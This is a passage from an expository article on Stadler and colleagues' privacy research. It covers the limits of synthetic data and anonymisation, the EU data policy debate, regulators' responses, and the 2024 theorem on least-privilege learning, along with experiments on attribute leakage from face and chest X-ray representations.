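In *Why the search for a privacy-preserving data sharing mechanism is failing*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Computational Science*, Stadler and Troncoso drew a much wider conclusion from these results and from earlier failures of anonymisation. The comment concerns microdata, or detailed records about individuals. Researchers value these records because they contain rare patterns and can be used to answer questions nobody has thought of yet.

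Stadler and Troncoso argue that the richness of microdata also makes it hard to protect. The Texas records had 18 attributes, which can form more than 260,000 combinations, and any of these might single somebody out. A data holder can try to guess which combinations an attacker will know, but will often guess wrong. Blurring them all would remove most of the data's value. They compare the search for a method that avoids this choice to "chasing rainbows".

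They also explained why people keep trusting new methods. Developers report how little an attacker learns from their output, but don't check whether the attacker would have learned more from the real data or from the output of a simpler technique. Developers also rarely attack their own systems or measure the risk to the people most vulnerable to an attack.

Their advice depends on how well the data holder can specify the task. For example, if researchers want to answer a fixed set of questions about patients' genomes, encryption can let them compute the answers without seeing the records. If they want to explore clinical trial data freely, technology will offer only weak protection, and the data holder should also rely on legal and procedural limits. The authors asked policymakers to write guidelines that match techniques to uses and recommend ways to test those techniques. They accepted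 that some data-driven businesses might not be possible under strict privacy guarantees.

*Purpose First* (Stadler, Troncoso and Kolbe-Guyot, 2025) applied this argument to the European Union's plans to create shared "data spaces" for particular sectors and make data easier to reuse. EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT), where Melanie Kolbe-Guyot worked, published the paper. According to Stadler's summary, the EU's plans rely too heavily on PETs and don't adequately recognise the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. The paper calls on policymakers to start from the intended purpose, evaluate each case thoroughly and make the whole chain of data suppliers transparent.

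Stadler had gone further on a 2023 panel, which she describes in *Rethinking Data*. She wanted regulators to replace "release then evaluate" with "evaluate then release", and said society should sometimes refuse to share data if no safeguard works well enough.

Starting from the purpose is sensible, and others have since proposed a similar approach. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) describes a framework in which data holders first consider the purpose and the recipients. They can then either fix the highest acceptable risk and see how useful the data remains, or fix the accuracy they need and see how much distortion they can accept. This makes the advice more practical, because a hospital can't tell from Stadler's measure of privacy gain whether 0.8 is good enough.

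The policy argument is open to several objections. The comment says that synthetic data has the same trade-offs as older methods, but the team's own results were more mixed, and a trade-off can become less severe as methods improve. Legal and procedural limits fail too. In the Mainz case, police obtained Luca data through a health department without any legal basis, so even weak technical protection may be well worth having as a second barrier.

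The third objection is that withholding data also does harm. *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Lisbon Council, blames "fragmented and overly cautious implementation" for making European data rules less effective, and urges policymakers to adopt these technologies now. The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) likewise treats large amounts of high-quality data as essential for building AI models and improving health care. Stadler and her co-authors don't deny these benefits. But a policy of refusing doubtful releases needs some estimate of the research that would be lost, and neither the comment nor Stadler's summary of *Purpose First* gives one.

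### Influence on regulators

The team released its testing software as an open-source library. C4DT's *Synthetic data privacy evaluation* describes how users can choose a privacy concern and estimate the gain for a particular record.

Stadler says that several industrial partners use the framework and that she presented the paper, on request, to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the French data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions. Her CV also lists a 2024 panel on synthetic data at the European Commission. According to Stadler, a technical report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre and the EDPS's *TechSonar* report for 2021–22 both cite the framework as a reference for evaluation.

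This is her own account, and it doesn't show that these bodies agree with her. Her paper isn't among the three readings the EDPS recommends on its web page about synthetic data. One of the three, *Multipurpose synthetic population for policy applications* (Hradec, Craglia and colleagues, 2022), is probably the JRC report she means. According to its abstract, synthetic data can have the "best value/effort performance" of the available privacy techniques. *Exploring Synthetic Data Validation*, an article on the website of the FCA, the British regulator, also calls synthetic data an effective way to make the use of financial data safer.

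Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, comes closer to her view. Its guidance, *Synthetic data*, warns that organisations sometimes cannot find an acceptable balance between usefulness and protection, and gives the example of fraud detection, where analysts need the outliers.

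## A proof about what machine-learning representations leak

Stadler's case against synthetic data rests mainly on experiments, but her work on machine-learning representations led to a theorem. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues proved it in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024). Stadler and Kulynych were equal first authors of the paper, which appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

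Suppose an app uses a company's machine-learning model to check whether the person in a photograph is smiling. Uploading the photograph would also show the company the person's skin colour, age and living room. Instead, the phone can run the first part of the model and send only the resulting numbers, called a representation. The company's computers run the rest of the model on those numbers to get the answer. In collaborative training, phones similarly send updates to a shared model and keep the data on the device.

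Song and Shmatikov found in 2019 that the features a model extracts to classify gender also reveal race, though users hope that such features reveal only what the task needs. Several groups of researchers suggested training models whose representations contain what the task requires and, in the words of one group, "nothing else". They called this least-privilege learning, but none defined it precisely.

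### From computer security to machine learning

The principle of least privilege is one of eight design principles for secure computers that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. They recommended giving each program and user only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit damage from accidents and errors, and compared this to the military's "need-to-know" rule. For example, an airline might let a reservation agent book seats but not print the passenger list.

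That works because booking and printing are separate actions, so the software can allow one and refuse the other. A representation usually can't be divided this way, since the numbers that indicate a smile may also indicate the shape of a jaw. Stadler and her co-authors therefore defined a privilege in machine learning as the ability to infer a particular attribute, such as gender.

### Fundamental leakage

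They began with the rule that a representation must not help anyone infer any attribute except the task's label. This rule is too strict, because if the company can tell whether someone is smiling, it can also infer any attribute that matches "smiling" in nearly every case.

Stadler and her co-authors therefore allowed for what they call fundamental leakage, which is whatever an attacker could infer from the correct label alone. In the face dataset they used, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with the label "male", so a service that correctly predicts the first label reveals a little about gender, however well it protects everything else. Users might not expect this small leak, and it could contribute to discrimination. Companies can't list every attribute that a label partly reveals, so the authors suggest testing the most sensitive ones and telling users the results.

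The remaining question is how much the representation adds to the label. The authors measure this as

gain = log₂(accuracy with the representation ÷ accuracy without it).

Both accuracies are for an attacker who already knows the label and always makes the best possible guess. If he can guess gender correctly 60% of the time from the label alone and 75% of the time from the label and the representation together, his gain is log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.60), or about 0.32.

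A representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with bound γ (gamma) if the attacker's gain is at most γ for every attribute. At γ = 0, the representation reveals nothing about any attribute beyond what the label already reveals. The authors measure utility with the same formula, comparing how often the company predicts the label correctly with and without the representation.

### The theorem

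If every label is possible for every input, a representation cannot have utility above γ and also satisfy the least-privilege principle with bound γ.

The condition concerns the label that somebody recorded for a photograph. People disagree about what counts as a smile and sometimes click the wrong button, so even a broad grin has some chance of being labelled "not smiling".

Suppose the company is right 50% of the time by guessing and 80% of the time with the representation. The utility is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.68, so no bound below 0.68 can hold for all attributes. With any model and any training method, there is at least one attribute for which the representation multiplies the attacker's accuracy by about 1.6 or more, on top of anything he learns from the label.

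The proof relies on a quantity called maximal leakage, the largest gain the representation gives about any attribute of the photograph when the attacker doesn't know the label. It has a simple formula,

L = log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z | x),

where P(z | x) is the chance that photograph x produces representation z. For each possible representation, one takes the photograph most likely to produce it, and then adds up these chances.

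Predicting the label is one way of learning about the photograph, so the utility can't exceed L. Now suppose the attacker learns the label. This would normally rule out some photographs and leave less for the representation to reveal. But if every label is possible for every photograph, the label rules out none of them. The formula depends only on which photographs are possible, not on how likely each one is, so the maximal leakage is still L. Therefore

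utility ≤ L = L given the label ≤ γ.

The theorem does not apply when the data fully determine the label. If a record contains a date of birth and the task is to check whether the person is over 18, the phone can work out the answer and send only "yes" or "no", which reveals nothing beyond the label. But when every label is possible for every input, the only representations that achieve γ = 0 are unrelated to the input and therefore useless.

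### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem sets no minimum amount of uncertainty about the label, and the attribute that leaks need not be one that anyone cares about. For example, suppose half of all photographs appear to show a smile, and the recorded label matches that appearance 80% of the time. The phone sends a single bit indicating whether the photograph appears to show a smile, which is close to the least it could send and still be useful. The company is right about the label 80% of the time, so the utility is 0.68, and by the theorem some attribute must leak at least that much.

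One such attribute is a made-up ticket number. If the label agrees with the look, the photograph gets a random number from 1 to 4, and otherwise it gets a 5. Each number occurs 20% of the time, so an attacker who knows only the label has a 20% chance of guessing it. With the bit, the attacker also knows whether the label and the look agree, and the chance rises to 0.8 × ¼ + 0.2 × 1 = 40%. That is a gain of 1, well above 0.68, but people would have little reason to mind a stranger guessing their ticket number.

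Suppose the label and the look disagree in only one of a million photographs, and there are 999,999 numbers for the photographs where they agree and one for the photographs where they don't. The bit raises the attacker's chance from one in a million to two in a million, which is still a gain of 1. If the label and the look never disagree, the gain drops to 0, because the bit and the label are the same. The theorem applies with even the slightest uncertainty because the measure compares chances by their ratio, even when both are negligible.

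The theorem shows that when labels are uncertain, a useful representation must reveal something beyond the label, but it doesn't show that this must include race, gender or anything else harmful.

The authors say the trade-off might be milder if some labels are impossible for some inputs, or if one counts only attributes that an attacker can identify efficiently. They object that limiting the attributes in this way would abandon the original promise. They also note that their measure is already weaker than standard privacy guarantees, because it averages over the population and does not protect the person at greatest risk.

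### The comparison with differential privacy

In local differential privacy, the phone adds noise before it sends anything, and the guarantee applies to any two photographs. Stadler and colleagues set the limit at 2^ε instead of e^ε and proved that any representation with this guarantee also satisfies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε. They concluded that least-privilege learning can't provide the alternative its proponents had hoped for, with less loss of utility.

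This conclusion seems too strong, because the two approaches have the same upper limit on utility but don't necessarily get equally close to it. In the smile example, sending the exact bit satisfies the least-privilege principle with γ = 1 and gives 80% accuracy. For local differential privacy with ε = 1, the phone must flip the bit a third of the time, which lowers accuracy to 60%. But sending the exact bit gives weaker protection, since it always reveals whether the photograph looks like a smile, while a user whose phone sometimes flips the bit can plausibly deny the answer.

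### The experiment with faces

To see whether more familiar attributes leak, the team used LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs with labels such as "smiling", "male" and "pale skin". They gave 20% of the photographs to the attacker and used most of the rest to train a neural network to predict one of 12 attributes. The attacker received the output of the network's last layer, the layer researchers expect to be most specific to the task, and trained a classifier to infer another attribute from it. The team repeated each experiment five times.

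For every task, the network leaked more about at least one other attribute than it gained on the task. The network that predicted smiles helped the attacker infer whether someone was white, and the one that predicted oval faces revealed a lot about gender. These results go further than the theorem because the team found leaks within a short list of ordinary attributes, without needing a made-up ticket number.

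For each task, they then tried to censor the attribute that leaked most by training the network to make it hard to recover. The censored attribute leaked less, but another leaked more, and in every case the leakage of at least one attribute still exceeded the task's gain. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

The same pattern appeared in earlier layers of the network, in a different network, in the updates that phones send during collaborative training, and in Texas hospital records. The team also trained a model to predict income from census data, using another censoring method. The model could leak race, sex, age and education, and for two of the four, the leak was larger than the gain in predicting income.

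A leak can exceed the task's gain and still be small. If 70% of people have the same label, even a perfect model gains only log₂(1 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.51, and a less accurate one gains less. The experiments show that these networks break the least-privilege principle, but the harm depends on which attribute leaks and how accurately an attacker can infer it.

### Later work on narrower goals

A hospital may need to hide only one or two attributes, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. Other researchers have studied this narrower problem. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much useful information can remain after one chosen concept, such as gender, is completely removed. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) adds a limit on the total information the representation may carry.

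*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) built directly on the idea of fundamental leakage. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone reveals a lot about the treatment.

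The usual way to hide the tube is to erase everything in the representation that is linearly related to it, which also removes much of what a simple model needs for the diagnosis. He and colleagues instead compared patients with the same diagnosis and erased only the differences between those with and without a tube. In the table, a score is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

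| Representation | Diagnosis, simple model | Attacker detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90.7% | 87.0% |
| Usual erasure | 73.1% | 77.1% |
| Erasure within each diagnosis | 86.5% | 76.7% |

The new method recovered most of the lost accuracy while protecting patients about equally well. The usual method had reduced accuracy for little benefit because it was designed to hide even what the diagnosis reveals anyway. This is good evidence that fundamental leakage is a useful concept in practice as well as in the theorem.

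Neither method hid the tube well, though. Both erase only linear patterns, and the attacker could use more complicated ones. In a separate test on 85 pairs of face attributes, the usual method left in place more than 90% of the leakage beyond the label. The medical result comes from one pair of attributes, and each test group had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with brain recordings. Differential privacy reduced the leakage of an attribute only at ε = 1, where the model was too inaccurate to be useful. However, the paper tested differential privacy during training, which protects the people in the training data, and not the local version, which protects the person whose recording the model converts.

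In *No More, No Less* (2026), Rauba, Seputis and colleagues applied the least-privilege principle to language models by limiting how much of a model's internal computation each request can use. In one test, they suppressed a small model's knowledge of chemistry while preserving its performance in other subjects. They cite the 2024 theorem as a possible limit on this approach. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because it concerns what an attacker can infer about a user's data, while they define a privilege as access to a model's capabilities.
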